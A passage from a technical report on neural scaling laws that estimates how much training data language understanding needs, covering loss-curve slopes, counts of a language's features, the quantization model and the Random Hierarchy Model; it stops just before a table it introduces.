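If a model learned slowly within the usable distance, its loss curve would be shallower, and the slope would depend on the model as well as the text. The theory therefore applies only to networks that learn short contexts fast enough. The team checked this on one dataset for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and the loss at each length approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell.

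They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two rows of the table show 95% intervals for the slopes of real training curves, first for the five smallest training sizes and then for the widest range they fitted.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
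| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted slope γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured slope, five sizes | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured slope, widest range | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

This is a good match, since the team did not fit either exponent to the training curves. On TinyStories, the measured slope drifts down as the fit includes larger training sets, but its interval still overlaps the prediction. Curves for different context lengths also nearly coincide after the theory's rescaling. For one LLaMA-style model, the curves overlapped best at a β of about 0.65, below the measured value, although the model's overall slope agreed with the prediction.

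The evidence is weaker for text that people wrote. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so WikiText is the only human-written test, and its value of γ comes from three points. Most long sequences of words never repeat, so the team couldn't calculate Hₙ by counting and instead estimated it from the losses of trained models at each context length. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but a forecaster still has to train a fairly good model before predicting the slope.

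### What these slopes imply for data

Halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is about 42 times as much at the TinyStories slope of α = 0.185, and about 136 times as much at the WikiText slope of α = 0.141. Halving the reducible loss twice at the WikiText slope would take more than 18,000 times the original amount of data.

These figures are sensitive to small errors in the slope. The stated uncertainty of ±0.025 for WikiText is one standard error, and it gives a range of roughly 65 to 390 times. A 95% range would be about 38 to 1,900 times. Calculating the slope from text statistics removes the need to count features, but it leaves a wide range for a single halving.

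The tests also covered only short contexts. Even with the most data, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. On WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the team used only the first. A much larger training set would let a model use correlations in the second range, so the slope could change in the range being forecast. If the first law continued, making the usable context 100 times longer would take about 5,800 times the data. The team leaves open whether the theory applies to models with trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

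### Power laws in data without any

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli and colleagues give a reason to doubt that power laws in the text cause the power law in the loss. They trained small Transformers to predict the next step of random walks. In one experiment, the walks ran over a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links, and each step followed one of the available links with equal probability. Neither the links nor the walks had any power-law structure, yet the loss above its floor fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75.

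The result is consistent with the theory of usable context. The next step of a random walk depends only on the current point, so a longer context adds nothing. All the improvement must come from learning the individual link probabilities more accurately, and the theory assumes that this part of learning is fast for natural text. But the result shows that a power law alone is no evidence for the theory's mechanism. The match between the predicted and measured slopes is stronger evidence.

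Another account, Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, explains the power laws by how the models work. It derives separate terms in the loss for a Transformer's width, depth and training. In this account, the training term has an exponent of one-third because of how models turn their outputs into probabilities. If that is right, measurements of text statistics will not always predict the slope.

In the same random-walk study, the data exponents hardly change as the artificial text becomes more realistic. They average 0.55 for text generated from word-pair frequencies, 0.47 and 0.46 for text sampled from one- and two-layer Transformers, and 0.51 for real web text, which had a slightly different training set-up. This suggests that an exponent may transfer from artificial data to English, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate from a benchmark. But it also makes the exponent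 a poor measure of how much there is to understand, since text generated from word pairs has a similar exponent to real text despite having no grammar beyond neighbouring words.

### Slopes with and without a floor

An exponent of 0.51 seems to conflict with the 0.141 measured on WikiText. The main reason is probably that the two teams treated the loss floor differently. Barkeshli and colleagues subtracted an estimated floor before measuring the slope, and they warn that skipping this subtraction can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the total loss, as did Hestness and colleagues in 2017.

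The later Chinchilla fit shows how large the effect can be. Its data exponent is 0.37 for loss above a floor of 1.82 nats, but for a very large model, the slope of the total loss on the same curve is about 0.14 at 1 billion tokens and 0.07 at 10 billion. These slopes are close to the WikiText and Baidu values, so all of these exponents could describe similar curves.

The floor affects the estimate of 136 times the data. The theory's formula describes the loss above the floor, but the team tested it against the total loss, and the two have the same slope only if the floor is negligible over the measured range. Otherwise, the loss above the floor falls faster than the total loss, and halving it would take about 6.6 times the data at an exponent of 0.37 or about 4 times at 0.51. Estimates from natural text therefore range from 4 to 136 times the data for a single halving, mainly because nobody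 knows the floor. CFQ has an advantage here because its floor is close to zero.

### What an average loss hides

Most of the loss reflects fairly simple regularities. In the TinyStories fit, about 60% of the fall in loss between a one-token and a 16-token context comes from the first four tokens. *Dmitry's Koan*, a forum post about interpreting neural networks, claims that patterns of three or four tokens account for almost all of what a large model gains over an untrained one. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several standard scaling results for language using two-layer Transformers with a context of only 100 tokens. A smooth loss curve may therefore be weak evidence that a model can follow a long argument.

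Such an average can obscure rare but important mistakes. Suppose a model predicts every token perfectly except where a sentence could refer to either of two people, and there it guesses. Each guess adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of loss. If 3% of tokens are of this kind, the excess loss is 0.021 nats, which is the target in the scientific-paper example. The model would meet it even though a 5,600-token paper would contain about 170 of these guesses, about 85 of them wrong. An attentive reader would surely notice that many confusions, so no single slowdown factor can fit every type of error.

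*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) found that abilities also differ greatly in how much text they need. The study compared versions of one language model trained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. Between 10 million and 100 million words were enough for the models to represent most of the grammatical and semantic features tested. Common-sense knowledge and the skills for typical language-understanding tasks took far more, and some were still improving at billions of words. An estimate for "language understanding" could therefore vary by a factor of 100 or more, depending on which of these abilities it includes.

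Natural text contains features in their true proportions, which is its main attraction but also another weakness as a test of robustness, because unusual combinations have little influence on the average loss. Measuring loss on a random sample of unseen text is like measuring error on a random CFQ split, where the \*-CFQ network did far better than on unfamiliar combinations. A loss curve from natural text would therefore reveal little about how well a model handles unfamiliar combinations, which robust understanding requires.

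### Why no loss value is enough

Loss is still a useful measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use it to compare their models (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

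That later stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This is a problem for any fixed loss threshold, because one model could meet a standard of understanding that the other fails. It also weakens the Direct Approach as a forecast, since reinforcement learning can make a model more competent without making its text harder to tell from a person's.

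Loss curves can also bend when developers change their methods. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, an anonymous forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests that OpenAI had fixed problems with pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research while scaling up. The bend shows that a stable slope is not enough for a forecast, because new methods can shift the whole curve within months. It does not refute a power law in the amount of data, because the horizontal axis is release date.

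Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skipped the conversion from loss to ability and predicted scores on several common benchmarks directly from the training budget. When the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law. This law predicted larger models' accuracy better than a two-stage method, in which errors from the first stage carry over into the second. For language understanding, a direct accuracy curve is probably a better basis for an estimate than loss, because the target can at least be a percentage of correct answers.

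The benchmark would still have to include enough rare constructions and unfamiliar combinations to show whether understanding is robust. Choosing them requires some inventory of what the language contains and what the training text leaves out. Forecasters can measure a natural-text curve without counting the language's features, but they need at least part of that count to design the test.

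## How many effective features a natural language has

Calculating the feature ratio F requires counting the features of both English and X-CFQ. The obvious features to count in X-CFQ are its 405 grammar rules, of which 74 combine phrases and 331 add words or properties. English has no agreed list of rules, and Tsarkov and colleagues did not say what they would count.

The effective number of features in a language would be the number of separate, equally common and equally difficult features that take as much training as the real ones. It is difficult to determine because real features overlap. X-CFQ, for example, has separate rules for different religions, but a network that can handle "Buddhist" has little left to learn about "Anglican". Features also differ in frequency, and some English constructions appear only once in tens of thousands of sentences. They differ in difficulty too, and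 a few new constructions raised the \*-CFQ network's error more than many new words did. Nobody appears to have measured the effective number for any language, so any estimate of it has to start from ordinary counts.

### English as a list of rules

The English Resource Grammar (ERG) is a computer grammar that linguists have been extending for about 30 years. It works out the structure and meaning of ordinary sentences and should reject ungrammatical ones. *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) counts 402 rules in the grammar, about 300 for syntax and the rest for word forms such as plurals. The grammar produced an analysis for 95.9% of 1,993 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

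Dividing 402 by 405 gives an F of about 1, which would make X-CFQ's questions about films and television as rich as English. However, Tsarkov and colleagues describe their benchmark as a tiny fraction of a full language.

The main reason is that X-CFQ counts words among its rules, while the ERG keeps them in a separate lexicon. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, give 298 syntactic rules and 44,366 lexical entries for the 2025 release. Comparing syntax alone gives F = 298/74 ≈ 4, and comparing words alone gives F = 44,366/331 ≈ 134. These two figures are more meaningful than the first, but they differ by a factor of 33, and combining them would require knowing how many words are as hard to learn as one construction.

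Even within syntax, one rule can apply far more often than another, though each counts as one rule. The ERG's head-complement rule joins verbs, nouns and adjectives to whatever completes them, and it applies several times in a typical sentence. Flickinger and Bond (2003) added a rule for measure phrases such as "a ten inch long string". They argue that any broad grammar needs both very general and very idiosyncratic rules.

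The total also depends on how much of the language linguists have described so far. *Bootstrapping Deep Lexical Resources* (2007) describes a version of the ERG with 77 phrase structure rules, 59 lexical rules and about 10,500 lexical items. Since then, the number of rules has nearly tripled and the lexicon has roughly quadrupled, although English has changed little. The 2024 version still could not handle "The harder the task, the more she relished it" or "Nobody move", and Flickinger planned to add more idioms.

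The number of rules of each type varies by language. *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023* (2023) lists 226 types of phrase structure rule, fewer than in English, but 504 types of lexical rule, five times as many as in English. This is partly because Spanish words have more forms, and partly because the grammar relies on a separate program to analyse words and uses lexical rules to interpret that program's labels.

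Notation can change a count even more. *The GF Resource Grammar Library* (Ranta, 2009) describes a library written in Grammatical Framework, a programming language for grammars. The grammars of different languages share one set of abstract tree structures, and each language has its own way of turning those trees into sentences. In this notation, a second language therefore shares much of its syntax with the first. The library now covers about 40 languages. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) uses it to express formal mathematics in ordinary language, with a grammar of 200 rules that expand into 87,000 context-free rules. Context-free rules are simpler and specify only which categories can combine, so every combination of details such as number and gender needs its own rule. F would be 0.5 using the first count and 215 using the second, for a grammar that covers only mathematical text.

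### Counts from corpora, catalogues and dictionaries

Linguists can also extract rules from sentences that people have parsed by hand. The best-known collection for English is the Penn Treebank, which includes about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Krotov, Hepple and colleagues extracted about 15,000 different rules from it in *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar* (1998). The number of rules showed no sign of reaching a limit. It grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so ten times as much text would yield about three times as many rules.

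Much of that growth came from how the treebank records structure. Its trees are flat, so noun phrases with one adjective and those with two follow different rules. When Krotov and colleagues removed every rule that a combination of other rules could reproduce, about 1,100 remained, and this number did approach a limit. But the smaller grammar parsed sentences less accurately, so some redundant rules carried useful information about which structures people prefer.

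Catalogues of constructions focus on patterns that general rules miss. The Russian Constructicon, an online database, has more than 2,200 entries. FrameNet, a project in Berkeley, catalogues about 1,200 types of situation for English, which it calls frames. Its commerce frames, for example, have roles for a buyer, a seller and goods, and words such as "buy" and "sell" evoke them. Both catalogues depend on their editors' choices and leave gaps, so their counts give a rough minimum for the number of features.

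The data on vocabulary are firmer. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates, from a large online test, that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 lemmas, or dictionary words. These belong to about 11,100 word families, which group words like "help", "helpful" and "helpless". The difference between the two totals is another case of overlap, since someone who knows "help" and "-less" can usually work out "helpless".

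### Bits and model features

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) avoid choosing a unit by measuring information. They estimate that an English speaker learns about 12.5 million bits, of which 12 million encode word meanings and only about 700 encode syntax.

To turn this into a value of F, we need the same measurement for X-CFQ. If each of its 405 rules takes as many bits as an average word in a 40,000-word vocabulary, about 310, F is about 100, but this only repeats the vocabulary count. At the 1,000 bits per rule used in the earlier capacity estimate, F is 31. Storage is also a poor guide to difficulty, since syntax takes up less than 0.01% of the bits in this estimate, yet new syntax was hardest for the \*-CFQ network.

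Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, count features in trained models, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This second network represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An entry might respond to mentions of a city or to errors in computer code. The researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training the autoencoder.

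In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features never became active, leaving roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million in use. A larger dictionary finds rarer features and also splits broad ones. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. The count therefore depends on how finely the researchers divided the model's activity, and no single dictionary size is correct. Many of these features concern places, people or code, so the count reflects knowledge of the world as much as knowledge of language.

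The table divides each count by X-CFQ's 405 grammar rules.

| What is counted | Source | Count | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a mathematical grammar, as written | *Symbolic Informalization* | 200 | 0.5 |
| The same grammar as context-free rules | *Symbolic Informalization* | 87,000 | 215 |
| ERG syntactic and lexical rules | Flickinger | 402 | 1.0 |
| ERG lexical types (classes of words that behave alike) | Zamaraeva and colleagues | 1,398 | 3.5 |
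| ERG lexical entries | Zamaraeva and colleagues | 44,366 | 110 |
| Spanish phrase structure and lexical rule types | *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023* | 730 | 1.8 |
| Penn Treebank rules | Krotov and colleagues | about 15,000 | 37 |
| Penn Treebank rules without redundant ones | Krotov and colleagues | about 1,100 | 2.7 |
| Catalogued constructions (Russian) | Russian Constructicon | about 2,200 | 5.4 |
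| Semantic frames | FrameNet | about 1,200 | 3.0 |
| Word families known at age 20 | Brysbaert and colleagues | 11,100 | 27 |
| Lemmas known at age 20 | Brysbaert and colleagues | 42,000 | 104 |
| Bits a speaker learns | Mollica and Piantadosi | 12.5 million | 31–100 |
| Active features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 1–12 million | 2,500–29,000 |

Without the mathematical grammar and the model features, F still ranges from 1 to 110. Most grammatical counts are below 6, and counts of words are around 100. "Buddhist" and "Anglican" count as one feature in the low values and as two in the high ones.

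### The quantization model

A count that predicts learning has to give more weight to common features than to rare ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that does this, in which a language model's abilities consist of separate skills or pieces of knowledge called quanta. One quantum might be continuing a numerical sequence, and another might be recalling a particular fact. In this theory, the network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, it learns the most frequently useful ones first, and their frequencies follow a power law.

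Number the quanta from the most to the least common. The share of predictions that depend on the k-th is

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

where ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. A larger α means that rare quanta matter less. Suppose that the loss on a prediction is b if the network lacks the quantum it needs, and a lower value, a, if the network has it. After learning the first n quanta, the network has an average loss of

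Lₙ = a + (b − a) · (p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network has not yet learned. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation:

p₍ₙ₊₁₎ + p₍ₙ₊₂₎ + … ≈ n^(−α) / (αζ)

The loss above the floor a therefore falls as n^(−α). The model learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many that the average looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of quanta learned is proportional to the network's size, and the loss falls as a power of size, with exponent α. They also assume that the network needs at least τ examples of each quantum to learn it. With D examples, the last quantum learned is the one for which D · pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as a power of D, with the smaller exponent α/(α+1).

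### How well the theory fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a toy dataset of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. It learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The measured exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 but the measured one was 0.45, because the network learned rare puzzles faster than expected.

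The evidence from language is weaker. Across six Pythia models, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with a slope of −1.083. To look for quanta, the team took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that a change to the model's parameters would affect similarly. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, which agrees with the prediction only because the uncertainty is at least 0.2. On the toy data, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method found about −1.1.

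This method doesn't provide the missing count either, because the researchers chose the number of groups, usually 400. On most tokens, the loss also fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Either most predictions use many quanta or learning is more gradual than the theory assumes. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

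### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The original theory treats quanta as independent, but later work suggests that they build on one another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on 91 small tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, and usually learned a combined task after its parts. This regularity disappeared when a task counted as learned at a share of each model's own best score instead of at a fixed accuracy.

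If one skill makes the next easier, the effort per feature depends on what the network has already learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds this dependence to the theory. For example, a network that has learned to square numbers can learn x⁸ as three successive squarings, which is much easier than learning it from scratch. A skill's priority is then its frequency divided by its difficulty given the skills already learned. If rarer skills also need more examples each, in proportion to k^δ, the data exponent becomes α/(1 + α + δ), and the loss falls more slowly.

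Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover the quanta of a network that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They found 13 with one stopping threshold and 22 with a finer analysis, while a hand-written program for the same task had 20. The two estimates differed by a factor of almost two, even though the task has a short, known set of rules. The team has not yet tested the method on ordinary text.

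How much a rare feature adds to the training required also depends partly on the training algorithm. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on two tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times, because the network started to make rapid progress on it after finishing the common one. Modern training algorithms adjust the size of each update, which stops common tasks from dominating throughout. In the extreme case, every skill takes the same time to learn and the data exponent rises from α/(α+1) to α. With α = 0.34, the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.34, closer to the 0.37 in the later Chinchilla fit.

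Two other revisions concern the limits on what a network can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so the number a network learns depends on both its size and the amount of unique text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the theory to architectures that differ in which tasks they can express. The effective number of features would then depend on the kind of network as well as the language.

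In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) reject the link between feature frequencies and the slope of the loss curve. They extend Liu's account from *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, in which the way models work fixes the exponents. In their view, feature frequencies mainly change the coefficients, which move the curve up or down. The random-walk experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* partly support this view, since the loss followed a power law even though the data had none.

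Other papers still attribute the slope to the long tail. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common, and so on. It shows that, given stated assumptions, the vocabulary keeps growing with the length of the text and the loss therefore follows a power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) uses the same kind of word frequencies to derive the effect of model width in a very simple language model, and its predictions closely match experiments on two collections of real text.

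This dispute doesn't matter much for the feature count. If Liu and Gore are right, nobody can infer feature frequencies from a loss curve, but the long tail is still visible in the text itself, whatever causes the curve's slope.

### Why the number depends on the error tolerated

The ERG's developers parsed about 114,000 sentences with it and counted how often each construction occurs. Flickinger reports 557,081 uses of the head-complement rule and two of the rule for years written out as "two thousand three". All 300 constructions occur at least once, but 30 occur fewer than ten times each.

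Those 30 constructions appear in at most 270 sentences, or 0.24% of the total. A system that had never learned them, a tenth of English syntax, could therefore still handle more than 99.7% of these sentences. The effective number of constructions is 270 if a 0.24% error is acceptable and 300 if it is not. If "robust" is read most strictly, as requiring a low error in every domain, the rare constructions count in full, because one of them may be common in some domain.

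Words and skills have much longer tails than syntactic rules. The next table shows the effect for two invented languages, with error defined as the share of uses that need a feature the system hasn't learned. The first language has 42,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The number of words needed is the smallest n for which 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n reaches the required share of the sum over all 42,000 words. The second has an unlimited number of skills that follow the quantization model with α = 0.34, the exponent for model size in the Chinchilla fit. The number of skills needed is the n at which n^(−α)/(αζ) equals the tolerated error.

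X-CFQ's generator evens out rule frequencies, so the calculation treats all 405 rules as equally common. At a 5% error, the system must have learned 95% of them, which gives X-CFQ an effective number of 385 rules.

| Tolerated error | Words needed | F for words | Skills needed | F for skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,500 | 14 | 66 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 14,000 | 38 | 500 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 24,000 | 62 | 3,900 | 10 |
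| 1% | 38,000 | 94 | 440,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 41,500 | 103 | 390 million | 950,000 |

F levels off at 104 for words because the vocabulary is finite, but it never levels off for skills. Each tenfold cut in error requires almost 900 times as many skills. So there is no single value of F to put into the formula, even if everyone agrees on what a feature is.

The estimate for the second language is also extremely sensitive to α. With the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, reaching 5% error would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ skills, which is implausible. That exponent was fitted to the total loss, with no floor subtracted, so it probably overstates the length of the tail. But a forecaster who can't measure the floor can't rule out values of α between 0.083 and the earlier value.

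A target for whole sentences is stricter still. If a sentence uses 20 skills and the system must get all of them right, keeping the error rate per sentence to 5% requires an error rate of about 0.26% per skill. In the second language, this raises the number of skills needed from 3,900 to about 24 million.

This is a problem for the recipe, in which the error threshold and F are separate choices. On X-CFQ, a lower error means applying the same 405 rules more reliably. In a language with a long tail, it also means learning features that did not matter at the higher threshold. F has to rise as the target error falls, so an F taken from a dictionary or a grammar is correct for only one level of error, which is not stated. To choose F for a given target error, a forecaster would need the frequency of each feature as well as the total number of features. The ERG's parsed sentences give these frequencies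 for about 300 constructions and 1,400 classes of words, but no comparable list exists for the meanings and skills that make up most of the tail.

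## How the data needed grows with the number of features

The feature ratio F enters the estimate as F^g, where the exponent g depends on how new features affect existing ones. Suppose a network must train on 1,000 sentences containing each feature, and every sentence contains five features. A language with 400 equally common features then requires 80,000 sentences. If the language grows to 4,000 equally common features and the dataset stays the same size, the new features dilute the old ones, and each appears in only 100 sentences. Getting back to 1,000 takes ten times the data, or 800,000 sentences, so g is 1.

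The network needs more data if it must see every pair of features together. There are about 80,000 pairs among 400 features and about 8 million among 4,000, so g is 2. But learning some features can also make others easier to learn. If every new feature were as easy to add as another religion in X-CFQ, g would be close to 0.

### How many combinations a network must practise

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, so the amount of data needed would become impractical if a network had to train on a fixed share of them. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested whether a network has to do this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built each task by choosing up to K modules from a set of M. In their main experiment, each module is a table of numbers, and a weighted sum of the chosen tables defines a small network. A second network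 receives an input and a description of the chosen modules, and must learn to reproduce the small network's output.

There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 4,960 from 32. Redhardt and colleagues counted how many tasks a network had to train on before it could explain 95% of the variation in the outputs of unseen tasks. That number grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, and Transformers needed fewer tasks than plain networks. Describing the modules in simple language worked as well as listing them directly. These results make it unlikely that a network needs a fixed share of all tasks, but they don't include an exponent, so they can't be used to tell whether g is 1 or 2. They also count tasks rather than examples, and the networks had an unlimited supply of fresh examples for each task.

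The team also proved that a general solution can be small. A network with O(1/√ε + M) neurons, meaning a number proportional to that sum, can imitate every task in the family to within an error of ε. It first adds up the chosen modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. It must then multiply the result by the input, which this type of network can't do directly. The proof gets around this with the identity

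xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximates each square with n straight line segments. The error of that approximation is at most 1/(4n²), so n only has to grow as 1/√ε. Going from 16 to 32 modules therefore at most doubles the network, whereas memorizing every set of three would take about nine times the capacity. The proof shows that this solution exists, but it does not guarantee that training will find it.

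In the experiments, the models learned a general solution only when the training tasks covered the modules well enough. Performance fell if one module never appeared, if the modules formed two groups that never mixed, or if a few modules were very rare. Making a few modules especially common did not reduce performance. With M = 16 and K = 3, the minimum number of tasks that can include every module and link them all is eight, because the first task covers three modules and each later one can add two. This minimum grows in proportion to M, so g can't stay below 1 here if it describes the number of tasks.

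The result for rare modules suggests a problem for English, where many constructions are rare. Redhardt and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the process that generates real data, so it is unclear which training texts would provide enough coverage.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, found a formula for the number of examples. Their Random Hierarchy Model is a highly simplified grammar. A label expands into a few high-level features, each of these expands into lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols that the network sees. The network has to work out the label from the symbols. Five numbers describe the task:

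- n_c is the number of labels.
- L is the number of levels of rules.
- s is the number of parts into which each feature expands.
- m is the number of alternative expansions for each feature, which the team calls synonyms.
- v is the number of different features at each level.

The rules are chosen at random and are equally common, and no two features share an expansion. For example, with n_c = 8, L = 3, s = 2, m = 8 and v = 16, each input has 2³ = 8 symbols. Producing it takes seven expansions with eight alternatives each, so there are 8 × 8⁷, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

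Networks with only two layers had to see a substantial share of all possible inputs. Deep networks needed far fewer examples:

P\* ≈ n_c · m^L

P\* is the number of training examples at which the error falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. In the example it is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Adding a fourth level doubles the length of each input to 16 symbols and the number of possible inputs rises to about 280 trillion, but P\* rises only to 32,768. Because the length d equals s^L, m^L equals d^(ln m / ln s), which is d³ here. The data needed therefore grows as a power of the length, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

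### Where the formula comes from

A deep network solves the task by discovering which groups of symbols are synonyms. This is possible because synonyms occur as often as each other with any given label, whereas groups that aren't synonyms usually don't. The formula gives the amount of data needed to detect these differences.

In the example, m · v = 128 different pairs of symbols can appear at a given position. Getting from one label down to that position takes three choices, each among eight alternatives, so there are m^L = 512 routes, or an average of four per pair. Because the rules are random, some pairs have more routes than others. The signal the network has to detect is this variation, which is typically 1/√4, or 50%, of the average.

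A training set with P examples contains about P/(n_c · m · v) that have a given label and a given pair at that position. With 4,096 examples, this is also four, so chance alone causes a variation of about 50%. Smaller training sets hide the signal in this noise. The two are equal when

m^L / (m · v) = P / (n_c · m · v), so P = n_c · m^L

The vocabulary size v cancels out. Making every group equally common with every label removed the signal, and deep networks' accuracy then stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

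Cagnetta and colleagues offer the formula as a rule of thumb for real datasets. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they assume three levels and 5 to 15 alternatives per feature. The formula then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But this agreement depends heavily on the assumed values. With five levels instead of three, the range would be about 31,000 to 7.6 million.

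The formula began as an experimental finding with a heuristic explanation. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that a deep network can learn such a grammar from roughly m^L examples. They train the network one layer at a time, starting with the symbols. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first group of symbols alone, and in doing so learns to represent synonyms in nearly the same way. The next layer then works on a shorter sequence. At the lowest level, the label probabilities of two groups that aren't synonyms differ by only about m^(−L/2). Detecting a difference that small takes about m^L examples, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

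The proof covers a favourable case. The network's layout matches the grammar's structure in advance, and ordinary training adjusts all layers at once. The bound also contains a factor that may grow as a power of the vocabulary size, so the finding that a larger vocabulary doesn't increase the data needed still rests on experiments and the heuristic argument.

### The value of g depends on which rules are added

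A formula for the data and a known number of rules are enough to calculate g. The example grammar has m · (n_c + (L − 1) · v) = 320 rules. The table shows the g that would link the growth in rules to the growth in data when one setting changes at a time.

| Change | Rules | Examples needed | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 4,096 | – |
| Twice as many features per level | 576 | 4,096 | 0 |
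| Twice as many alternatives per feature | 640 | 32,768 | 3 |
| Twice as many labels | 384 | 8,192 | 3.8 |
| One more level | 448 | 32,768 | 6.2 |

No single g fits even this simple grammar. A larger vocabulary requires no extra data, but a deeper grammar requires far more than one would expect from the number of new rules. Similarly, in \*-CFQ, adding hundreds of leaf rules raised the error less than adding a few non-leaf rules did. A forecaster would therefore need separate values of g for words and syntax.

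The model does support one assumption behind the recipe, that extra features multiply the data requirement by the same factor throughout learning. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much a network's internal representation changed when they swapped synonyms. When they plotted this change against training size divided by P\*, the curves for different grammars nearly coincided. The assumption may not hold for natural language, where rules differ in frequency and the network would learn them at different times.

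### When new constructions help

Rules in the Random Hierarchy Model are random, so one rule can't help much in predicting another. Constructions in real languages have more in common. Moisio and colleagues tested whether learning some constructions helps a model learn others, using noun phrases such as "a cat on a mat" from the COGS benchmark. In the training data, these phrases appear only as objects, as in "Mary saw a cat on a mat". In the test sentences they are subjects, and a Transformer trained on the original data got 0% of these sentences right.

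Accuracy rose to 32%, with a large standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs, when the training data also included noun phrases with participles, such as "a dog eating a bone", as both subjects and objects. When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy stayed at 0.2%. The network apparently had to be trained on one kind of complex phrase in both positions before it would treat another kind as interchangeable with it.

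A second experiment added more constructions step by step. Each row of the table keeps the additions from the rows above.
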